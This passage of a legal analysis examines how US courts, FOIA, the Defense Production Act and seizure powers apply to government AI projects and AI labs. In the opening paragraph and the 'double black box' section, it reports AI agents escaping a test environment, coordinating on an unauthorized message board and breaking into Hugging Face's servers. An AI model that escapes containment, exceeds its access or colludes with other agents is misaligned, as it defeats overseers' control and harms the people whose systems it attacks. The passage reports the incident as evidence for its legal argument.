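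The government now has more evidence that AI can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the break-in is evidence about what models do when they run, and the government would still have to connect a particular paper with a particular disaster. That would be difficult for most papers, which describe one improvement among many, but easier for a paper that gives a complete recipe for a model that designs biological weapons.

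Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releasing models would be easier to defend if it had clear standards, quick decisions and court review. Even a valid secrecy law might not work very well, because people can copy AI research instantly and may be able to use it on ordinary computers, whereas building a bomb takes rare materials.

These protections mostly help independent researchers. People who join a classified government project sign agreements to submit their writing for review, and the Supreme Court enforced one against a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). If the government took over a lab, it probably wouldn't need a new law to silence the staff who stayed.

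### The Freedom of Information Act

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request an agency's records without giving a reason, and can sue if the agency refuses or misses its deadline, which is normally 20 working days. A refusal is enough of an injury to sue over, so the resident and the watched woman could bring a FOIA case even if they lacked standing to challenge the model itself. The agency has to justify withholding each record, and the judge can read the record in private.

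FOIA does not cover the President, his closest advisers or the National Security Council, so a project run directly from the White House might be exempt. It also does not normally cover files that only a private company holds.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has nine exemptions, and Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether officials had classified a record properly, and a year later Congress overrode President Ford's veto to allow that review. FOIA is therefore unusual in requiring judges to check classification decisions. In practice, judges give the agency's sworn explanation substantial weight and seldom order the release of classified records.

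Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The Pentagon used it to withhold records about Project Maven, an early military AI project that picked out objects in drone footage, at first with help from Google. When The Intercept asked for records about Google's part, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and released none, citing a law on "critical infrastructure security information". That law deals largely with things like explosives storage and pipelines, so it was a strained basis for withholding software research. An agency that relies on it for a whole batch of records also avoids reviewing each page.

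An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in a secret attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist requested records about the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In 1976 an appeals court accepted this kind of answer in principle. The watched woman would almost certainly get a Glomar response, which would not help her prove her injury.

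An agency can lose the right to give a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist, if officials discuss the subject publicly. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's Glomar response about drone strikes because the President and other officials had spoken publicly about the strikes. The CIA then admitted that it had records but withheld their contents, and the courts allowed it to do so.

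### The disclosure suits of 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing unit, used to publish evaluations that told outsiders something about frontier models. It had published more than 40 when officials told it to stop in June, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments for the text, participants, terms and legal authority of the government's framework for vetting new AI models. The group's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities, and requests an index giving the reasons for withholding any record.

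Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that it does not seek the classified tests that decide which models the framework covers. The group argued that secret rules prevent judicial review because "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) found nearly everything of interest blacked out.

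The group narrowed its request in mid-September. On October 30 the government withheld everything it had found, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. On legal authority, the government identified only a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by November 6.

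The government's case for withholding the framework looks weak in places. The government now cites Exemption 1, but in August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the President's order classified the testing process and the threshold for coverage but not the framework. Officials may classify a record after someone requests it, but only document by document and with a senior official involved, so the judge can ask who classified the framework and when.

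The government also cites Exemption 5, which protects privileged communications within the government. Officials went over the framework with companies in early August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which makes it hard to call the document internal. Courts also distinguish advice given before a decision from the rules an agency applies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, similarly called such decisions "textbook public records" in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. The government has a stronger case for withholding the trusted partners' names, which it says come from confidential customer lists that companies supplied.

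The second suit is at an earlier stage. On July 31, The War Horse, a nonprofit news outlet, asked the Pentagon for records showing how its senior leaders, including Secretary Pete Hegseth, use generative AI, and whether they were putting classified or sensitive material into commercial tools. The Pentagon did not produce the records in time, and the legal group Democracy Defenders Fund sued on the outlet's behalf on September 15, according to its *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026). There has apparently been no public ruling. The suit is mainly about delay, so the most likely early win is a schedule for producing records, after which the Pentagon could still claim exemptions.

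Delay is a serious weakness of FOIA as a way to get information about AI. The government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests. AI labs can release several new models in that time.

Another statute requires federal advisory committees with outside members to open their meetings and records. Three watchdog groups invoked it in November against Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future warfare whose members include Elon Musk. Project on Government Oversight's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the panel has been meeting in private. The law could make advice from AI executives public, but not the work of a project's own staff.

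### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, who has worked on national security in the White House, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes secret agencies even harder to hold to account. An advanced model is one black box, because even its developers often cannot explain why it produced a particular answer. The agency is another, because classification hides its work from the public and from most judges and legislators. Democracies normally rely on a few insiders, such as agency lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees, to check what the public cannot see. Deeks worries that these insiders will have access to the model and still not understand it.

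If the government declassified everything, the first black box would remain, but it would probably matter less than her metaphor suggests. Ordinary documents, such as test results and warnings, would contain most of the injured man's evidence of carelessness. But he might still struggle to show that a safer choice would have prevented the error.

The woman under surveillance would have more trouble. Declassified files might show that a model gave her a high risk score and that an analyst relied on it. If nobody can explain what produced the score, a judge cannot easily decide whether the government had good reason to search her messages. An officer's hunch is opaque too, but a judge can question the officer about it. An expert can test a model by running it again with one fact about the woman changed and seeing whether the score changes.

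That kind of test requires access, so secrecy makes the technical problem worse. The Hugging Face break-in shows how much outsiders can learn with access. OpenAI invited two independent groups to investigate. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and how about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI and the investigators published their findings within roughly six weeks. The transcripts record what the agents wrote and did but do not fully explain why. Such a record could still help a court a great deal in deciding who was negligent, but a classified project could withhold it.

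## Standing, political questions and deference to the executive

The woman who thinks the model is watching her can get past sovereign immunity with a constitutional claim and still lose. The judge may find that she lacks standing because she cannot show that the project has harmed her. He may find that her claim raises a political question, which no federal court will decide for any plaintiff. Or he may decide the merits but rule for the government because he defers to its judgment about security.

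If a plaintiff challenging government surveillance loses for lack of standing, someone with better evidence can still bring the same claim. If the judge calls the issue a political question, no one can bring the claim, and opponents have to persuade Congress or the voters. If she loses because the judge defers to the executive, the judge has ruled that the surveillance was lawful, and the government can cite that ruling in later cases.

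People sometimes loosely call the political question doctrine "abstention". Abstention usually means that a federal judge who has power to hear a case leaves it to a state court, for instance because the state is already prosecuting the plaintiff. The state court can still decide that plaintiff's claim, whereas normally no court will decide a claim that raises a political question.

### Proving an injury that the government keeps secret

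Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The injury must be the plaintiff's own, and it must have happened already or be about to happen. The watched woman's difficulty is proving her injury, while the resident's fear of a catastrophe raises other problems.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued over an Army program that collected information about civilians. They had learned of it from a former intelligence officer's account in a magazine, and they argued that it discouraged people from speaking freely. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four, because they had shown no specific harm beyond their unease at the program's existence. Justice William Rehnquist, who voted with the majority, had earlier told a Senate committee, as a Justice Department lawyer, that the suit did not belong in court.

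*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) concerned a 2008 statute that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who talked to likely targets sued on the day it became law. Justice Alito, writing for a majority of five, held that they lacked standing because their injury was not "certainly impending". Before any injury could occur, the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, do so under this statute rather than another power, get a secret court's approval, succeed in the interception, and capture a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had paid to fly abroad and talk in person, but Alito held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception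 was as likely as most of the future events that courts accept.

The government could have settled the point by telling the judge in private whether it was listening. Alito rejected that idea in a footnote, because the plaintiffs had to prove their own standing and a terrorist might sue just to find out if anyone was watching him. That worry is reasonable, but it means a person under surveillance can't prove standing without a fact that only the government has. Alito also noted that criminal defendants could challenge the program, since prosecutors had to notify them before using such evidence. The Justice Department then found that prosecutors had not been giving that notice, and changed the practice later in 2013.

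The woman's position is weaker than either group's, because both knew that a program existed. A leak could help her, as it helped the American Civil Liberties Union when a newspaper published the order to its phone company. She would also have a stronger claim if the model read all the traffic on a network she uses, because much of the guesswork in *Clapper* was about whom the government would target. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made a similar argument about the interception of internet traffic. In 2021 an appeals court ruled that the foundation had enough evidence of standing for a trial, but ended the case because of the state secrets privilege.

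She may also have to show that the surveillance caused her concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to other businesses could sue over the false flags. Reading her private messages probably counts as concrete harm, but using a model to compute a risk score from public records may not if nobody used the score.

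If she does prove an injury, the government might say it has stopped watching her and ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there is nothing left to remedy. It made the same argument against a man it took off the no-fly list during his lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would never put him back on the list for the same reasons.

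### Questions that courts refuse to answer

The modern political question doctrine comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), in which voters complained that Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, and listed six signs of a political question:

1. The text of the Constitution commits the issue to another branch.
2. There is no legal standard that judges could find and apply.
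3. A court could not decide without first making a policy choice that is not for judges.
4. A court could not decide independently without showing a lack of respect for another branch.
5. There is an unusual need to stick, without question, to a political decision already made.
6. Different branches might embarrass the country by giving different answers.

One of these can be enough. The last three, read literally, could cover much of foreign policy, but the Court warned in the same opinion that a case is not beyond judges' reach just because it touches foreign relations.

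Among the later cases, *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973) is probably the most useful to a government defending an AI project. After Ohio guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University in 1970, other students asked a federal court to supervise the Guard's training, weapons and orders. The Supreme Court refused, five to four. The Constitution gives Congress the power to organize, arm and discipline the militia, and the majority thought that training a military force was among the activities least suited to judges. Government lawyers could make the same argument about training a military AI model. But the majority added that courts could still hear claims over specific unlawful acts, and a year later the Court let families of students who were killed seek damages.

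In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the owners of a factory in Sudan sued over a 1998 American missile strike. They disputed the government's claim that the factory was linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to decide the case because it would have had to judge whether the attack was justified. It said courts can still decide whether the government had legal authority to act. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed that the owners should lose but objected to applying the political question doctrine to claims based on a statute. His colleagues did not accept that limit, and in 2017 the same court dismissed statutory claims over a drone strike in Yemen. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the 2017 opinion, called congressional oversight of such strikes "a joke" in a separate opinion.

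Courts went furthest in refusing to hear an individual's claim in Al-Aulaqi's case. In 2010 he asked a federal judge to stop the government from killing his son, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials accused of planning terrorist attacks. Judge John Bates held that the father had no standing to sue for his son and that the case raised political questions. He admitted that it was unsettling to find a President's decision to kill a citizen abroad unreviewable in some circumstances. A drone killed the son in 2011, and the family sued for damages. Another judge of the same court held that the political question doctrine did not bar this second case, but dismissed it because no law gave the family a right to damages. The first ruling is therefore weak support for the idea that courts cannot hear a citizen's constitutional claim in wartime.

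The Supreme Court narrowed the political question doctrine in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Congress had passed a statute letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to do this for one boy, and lower courts called the dispute a political question because it touched on the status of Jerusalem. Chief Justice Roberts answered that deciding whether the boy had a right under the statute, and whether the statute was constitutional, was ordinary work for judges and didn't require them to decide who owned Jerusalem. He considered only the first two signs from *Baker*. The boy's family lost on the merits in 2015, when the Court held that the statute interfered with the President's power to recognize foreign governments.

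### The Alien Enemies Act and troops in American cities

In two disputes that began in 2025, President Trump used statutes that give presidents extra power in an emergency, and his lawyers argued that judges could not question whether the emergency existed.

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the President detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or during an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign government. In March 2025 President Trump invoked it against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, which led to the deportation flights that Judge Boasberg tried to stop. The Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders 5–4, holding that the detainees should have filed habeas petitions, the traditional way to challenge a detention, where the government was holding them. But all nine justices agreed that judges could review these removals, as Vladeck stresses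 in *The End of the Alien Enemies*.

In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against the President's use of a wartime deportation law. According to Lawfare, the panel treated his findings of fact as unreviewable but decided for itself what the statute meant. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Suffers New Setback on Use of Wartime Deportation Law* quotes the panel's reasoning that encouraging people to migrate illegally is not the modern equivalent of sending "an armed, organized force". Opponents of an AI project could likewise accept everything the President says about a rival and argue that the statute he relies on still does not allow what he did.

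The full court vacated that ruling to rehear the case. A brief from the South Carolina Attorney General argued that the political question doctrine barred any review of the President's determinations. A brief on the Cato Institute's website (2025) argued that courts can always review a "manifestly unauthorized exercise of power". In *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026), the Fifth Circuit adopted neither view and dismissed the appeal as moot, because the government had meanwhile removed all three named plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. Vladeck considers the litigation a practical defeat for the government, which has apparently removed nobody under the Act since March 15, 2025. He also sees a drawback in this outcome, since no binding ruling prevents a President from trying again.

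The troop cases produced clearer law. A federal statute lets the President take command of a state's National Guard if there is an invasion, a rebellion or danger of one, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". President Trump used it in June 2025 to send 4,000 guardsmen to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and California sued. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges rejected the government's argument that the case raised a political question. They adopted Kavanaugh's view that the doctrine belongs in constitutional cases. They also reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress, not the President, the power to decide when to call out the militia, so courts would be favoring the President over Congress if they ignored the limits Congress had set.

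The government had also relied on *Dalton*, the shipyard case. The Ninth Circuit replied that the base-closing statute had set no conditions on the President's choice, while the statute in this case set three. To decide how much deference they owed him, the judges turned to *Martin v. Mott*, an 1827 case about a New York militiaman who refused to serve in the War of 1812, in which the Supreme Court held that the President's judgment that an invasion threatened was conclusive. They read *Mott* as a reason to give the President's judgment great deference, but not to accept it automatically. Protesters had thrown concrete at officers and rammed a federal garage with dumpsters, and the judges thought that was enough to let the deployment continue for the time being.

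In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), decided that December, the Supreme Court refused to let the President carry out a similar Guard deployment in Chicago. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, so before deploying the Guard, the President would need legal authority to enforce the laws with soldiers and would have to be unable to enforce them that way. It expressly left open whether courts can review a President's findings. Kavanaugh, by then a justice, agreed with the result but wrote that a President would have "great discretion" over such a finding, citing *Egan*, the security clearance case.

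On October 23, 2026, by contrast, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld an injunction against the National Guard deployment in Los Angeles, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. The governor's press release, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), quotes the court as saying that calling the protests a rebellion was not "a colorable assessment". Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, approves of the ruling but notes that it had little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months earlier.

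The government also avoided a final appellate ruling on its National Guard deployment to Portland. An appeals panel sided with the President 2–1 in October 2025, but the court agreed to rehear the case (OPB, *Federal appeals court will rehear case over National Guard deployment to Portland*, 2025). In February 2026 the administration asked to drop a later appeal, which left a permanent injunction in place (Wilson, *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal over Oregon National Guard*, 2026). If a district judge ruled against one part of an AI project, the government could likewise accept the loss and keep using its legal theory elsewhere.

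### Does a race with a rival state make everything a political question?

Government lawyers might argue that an AI race puts the whole project beyond the courts. The broadest recent support for such an argument is Judge James Ho's concurrence in *W.M.M.*, which no other judge joined. Ho would have upheld the Alien Enemies proclamation on the ground that judges may not review a President's finding of an invasion. Adapted to AI, the argument needs five premises:

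1. A rival state is trying to build a more powerful model first, and its success would endanger the country.
2. The Constitution gives defense and foreign affairs to the President and Congress, not to judges.
3. Every decision about the project affects the race, so every decision is about defense.
4. Judges have neither the legal standards nor the knowledge to review these decisions.
5. A court order against the project would help the rival.

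An outside laboratory might claim that the Energy Department broke a statute by training a model without the independent safety test that Congress had ordered it to buy from that laboratory. The watched woman might claim that the government violated her rights by using the model to search her messages without a warrant. The resident might claim that racing to build AI at all is unwise.

A judge would probably accept the first premise on the President's word. Ho notes that courts never question a declaration of war by Congress, and he sees no reason to treat a President's proclamation of invasion differently. But the rival's progress is irrelevant to whether the department ran the test, unless Congress made an exception for emergencies. It matters somewhat to the woman's claim, because an urgent threat can make a search more reasonable. It is the central issue in the resident's case, because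 he has to argue that racing is more dangerous than losing the race.

The second premise is true, but Congress is one of the two branches in charge of defense, and a department that ignores a safety statute is defying Congress. The government could reply that the statute unconstitutionally restricts the commander in chief, but under *Zivotofsky* a court can decide whether it does. Power over defense also does not include power to ignore the woman's rights. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which concerned an American whom the military was holding as an enemy fighter, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "a state of war is not a blank check for the President". The premise does hold against the resident, because he wants a judge to make defense policy.

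The third premise is the weakest. Almost anything a government does affects its strength, including setting tax rates, yet courts regularly hear tax cases. Searching one woman's messages does not involve deciding how fast to train. Deciding how much to test before training does require weighing speed against safety, but in the laboratory's case Congress has already made that decision. The premise does describe the resident's claim accurately, because he objects to the race itself.

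As for the fourth premise, a judge can find out whether a required test took place without knowing anything about machine learning. The woman's claim is harder because someone has to explain what the model did, but courts can draw on many precedents about what counts as an unreasonable search. No law specifies how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking to stay ahead of a rival. That lack of a standard is the second factor in *Baker*, and it probably defeats the resident's claim in this form.

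The fifth premise could be true of all three claims, but it is mainly an argument about remedies. A judge who worries about delay can rule on the law without halting the project, or give the department time to comply. The order the woman wants, to stop searching her messages, would hardly slow the training. The Supreme Court also ruled against the seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War, despite the government's warning that a strike would endanger the troops.

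The argument therefore defeats the resident's suit but should not defeat the laboratory's or the woman's. It would be stronger against the laboratory if the statute were vague. If Congress had required only "appropriate" testing, a judge would have to consider how much testing is wise, and the laboratory's claim would begin to resemble the resident's. Where the suit is filed could matter too. The federal appeals court for California, where many AI labs are, now supports Kavanaugh's limit on the doctrine, but the one in Washington, D.C., where people often sue federal agencies, does not.

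### How far judges defer

A judge who agrees to decide such a case will usually give the government's predictions considerable weight. The leading example is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organization, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. A federal statute makes it a crime to give such an organization training or expert advice. The group sued before being prosecuted, and it had standing because the government had charged about 150 people under the statute and would not rule out prosecuting the group.

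The group lost, six to three. Roberts agreed that the statute restricted speech and that the government needed a strong justification. He found one in the judgment of Congress and the State Department that even peaceful help can free an organization's resources for violence, make it look legitimate and strain relations with allies. The government did not have to prove that this training would have those effects, because in national security it often has to act on informed judgment without firm evidence. Breyer, dissenting, wanted evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would contribute to terrorism. Roberts said that deference did not mean giving up the judges' role, and that the statute left people free to speak in the party's favor on their own.

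*Clapper* and deference to the executive together put someone who challenges an AI project at a considerable disadvantage. The harm she predicts usually has to be close to certain before a court will hear her case, while the government's prediction can succeed if it is informed and plausible. Lawyers can defend this difference because standing determines who may sue, while deference concerns who is right. But neither side can know much about what a model that has not yet been trained will do, so the outcome may depend on which side has to prove its prediction.

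Courts defer to the executive much more on facts and predictions than on the meaning of a statute. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading, and in the Chicago case it decided the meaning of "regular forces" without deferring to the President. Even on the facts, judges require some evidence. In the first Los Angeles ruling, covered in Law & Crime's *'Must be highly deferential'*, the judges refused to accept that a President could act on no evidence or that they had to uphold an absurd or bad-faith decision. In *Hamdi* the government relied on a short statement by a Pentagon adviser, and the justices required it to give the prisoner a fair chance to rebut the facts before a neutral decision-maker.

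The government's stated reason also has to be its real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record showed that officials had contrived it. That was not a security case, and judges look less closely for false reasons when security is at stake. *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is a reason to look more closely. The Court accepted the military's claim that it had to exclude Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Forty years later a judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that the government had withheld reports contradicting that claim. Judges still disagree about how much to trust the executive, as two courts did in 2026 over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

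Suppose Congress required an outside safety test before any large training run, unless the President found that the delay would endanger national security, and he made that finding because a rival was close behind. A judge following the Ninth Circuit would probably review the finding. She would decide for herself what kind of danger the statute meant, then ask for a sworn explanation from an official who knew how close the rival was. She might also read the intelligence in private. If it showed that the rival could catch up within weeks, she would almost certainly uphold the finding, even if other analysts disagreed. She would be more skeptical if the department had started the run before the President signed the finding, or if officials had been telling Congress that the rival was years behind.

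## Wartime and procurement powers over an AI company, and what the company can claim back

The lab's former owner lost his company all at once. A real government would probably start with a smaller step, such as ordering the lab to sell to it. The main American statute for such orders is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 to supply the Korean War.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

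Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President put defense orders ahead of a company's other work. An AI lab under such an order would have to process the Pentagon's requests before anyone else's, and willfully disobeying the order would be a crime. The Pentagon uses this power routinely. According to a guide from NDIA, a defense industry association, it helped get body armor and mine-resistant vehicles to troops faster.

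The President can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Officials used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. They have barely used it since, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Title I also lets the President make a company accept an order it does not want. The official text on GovInfo ties this power to "assuring such priority", which fits a company that would rather serve other customers first but is a poor fit for one that has never made what the government is asking for.

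The current Act does not let the government seize property. The 1950 version did, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. The latest renewal, a section of a spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that the President signed the bill on September 2.

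The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill that would renew the Act for longer, to September 2031, and would let the President use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August. The emergency requirement might restrain a President less than it seems to, because presidents often declare national emergencies and leave them in place for years.

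### Usage limits, retraining and weights

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Anthropic's model on its own terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Yona's *Anthropic Starts Legal Battle With Government Over “Supply-Chain Risk” Classification*. No court has therefore ruled on whether the Act covers such demands.

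The mildest demand the government could make is for the same model without the lab's usage limits. It would argue that it wants an existing product and objects only to the terms of sale. The Act's regulations let a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override that. The government could also cite the President's power to set conditions when he allocates services. The lab would answer that the limits are part of the product and that it offers no one a model without them. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly better argument because the allocation power is broad.

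The Act also forbids companies to charge higher prices or impose different terms for priority orders than for comparable orders, according to the text reproduced in FindLaw's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*. This gives the lab some help, because Congress apparently expected a compelled sale to take place on the seller's ordinary terms. But Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for the government. According to the law firm Jones Walker, it had built a version called Claude Gov with fewer restrictions, and it allowed uses that it denied to civilians, such as analyzing lawfully collected foreign intelligence. That makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that its limits are part of the product. Its best reply would be that it had never waived the two limits in dispute.

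An order to retrain the model is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies have long claimed that they can compel companies to make products they don't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that if Congress meant to grant such a power, it should have said so clearly. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

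Apple faced a similar demand in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to compel Apple, because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The government would have a stronger case against an AI lab under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion, whereas the FBI relied on a statute that only fills gaps in court procedure. A lab could also argue that making it remove a model's refusals violates its free speech rights, because this forces the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as expression.

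Third, the government could demand the weights. Labs normally sell the use of a model and keep the weights even from their largest customers, so this too would be an order for something they do not supply. The history of the Act also favors the lab, because in 1950 Congress wrote separate titles for placing orders and for requisitioning property, and it later let the requisitioning title expire. The government could reply that it is only buying a copy and that the lab keeps the original. That argument is somewhat weak when the lab cannot refuse the sale, but it would be stronger against a lab that already installs its weights on other companies' servers.

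The lab would have less success arguing that the President must first find that its model is "scarce and critical". The statute requires that finding only when the President controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service presents it as a general condition for using Title I. The President would need such a finding to ration AI chips among labs, but probably not to order one copy of one model.

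A company that receives a Defense Production Act order will most likely comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order, according to a lawyer Rozenshtein cites. That works if the government orders the company to lift usage limits, since the company can restore them if it wins. If the government demands model weights, it could keep a copy even after losing, so the company would need a ruling before it complied and would risk prosecution while it waited.

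The government may not have to issue an order, because, as Baker observes, the possibility of using such a power can be enough leverage. By late February, other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### Who pays if a compelled model injures someone

A lab that obeys a DPA order gets some protection. Under section 4557, nobody is liable for damages "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid (Justia, *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, 2019). The section does not expire with the rest of the Act (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a lab that obeyed an order in November would still be protected if the Act lapsed in December.

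Section 4557 most clearly protects a company against claims from customers whose orders it delayed. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied it to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because of Vietnam War production. Much of the government's pressure on the company had been informal, and the court thought the section could cover delays caused by such pressure. The ruling might help AI labs, because most of the government's control over them has also been informal. A lab would still have to show that the government's request was connected to the DPA.

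It is less clear whether the section also protects a lab from a claim by the man hospitalized because of its model. The words "directly or indirectly" seem broad enough to cover his claim. The government has argued that the section bars only claims by displaced customers, and the Supreme Court declined to choose between the two readings in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

In that case two chemical companies had made Agent Orange, a herbicide, during the Vietnam War under DPA orders they could not refuse. They contributed to a $180 million settlement with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses, then asked the government to reimburse them. The Court ruled against them six to two, because section 4557 gives a company a defense against lawsuits but does not promise that the government will pay if the company settles or loses. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the companies should at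 least have had the chance to prove that the government had implicitly promised to cover such losses.

A lab with enough bargaining power would therefore ask for a written indemnity under Public Law 85-804. This 1958 statute lets agencies make contracts that other procurement laws would forbid, if that would help national defense. Agencies have used it to cover contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. Officials otherwise cannot promise an open-ended sum, because federal law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not appropriated.

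The contract must define in advance the risk that the government will indemnify. For an AI lab, that might be the model escaping from its servers or helping somebody attack a power grid. The standard clause does not cover losses from willful misconduct by the contractor's senior managers. An indemnity would help an injured person, who could sue the company knowing that the government had agreed to pay its bill, though he would still have to overcome the company's own defenses. But an indemnified lab has less financial reason to be careful.

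### Seizing the company

In April 1952, with a steel strike hours away and American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills, but for the government. Two statutes allowed some seizures at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of the statutes, the requisition title of the Defense Production Act (DPA), too cumbersome for the crisis. Truman relied instead on his general powers as President and commander in chief.

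The Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that a President's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. He rejected the argument that command of the armed forces allowed Truman to take factories at home to keep them running. The owners got their mills back, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days.

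Later judges have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts a President's actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The President's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on events more than on theory.
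3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The President can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes but decided against it, and the statutes it did pass dealt with those disputes in other ways.

Suppose Congress passed a law that let the President take over any lab training a model above a stated size. The former owner could argue that the President had violated the law's conditions. If the President had complied with them, the owner would have little chance of getting the lab back, because courts are very unlikely to hold that Congress and the President together lack power over a technology with military uses.

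The Selective Service Act of 1948, one of two seizure statutes available to Truman, lets the President order goods for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. But it applies to "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use. That makes it a poor fit for a general-purpose model that millions of civilians also use, though it fits a model that a lab built for the Pentagon better.

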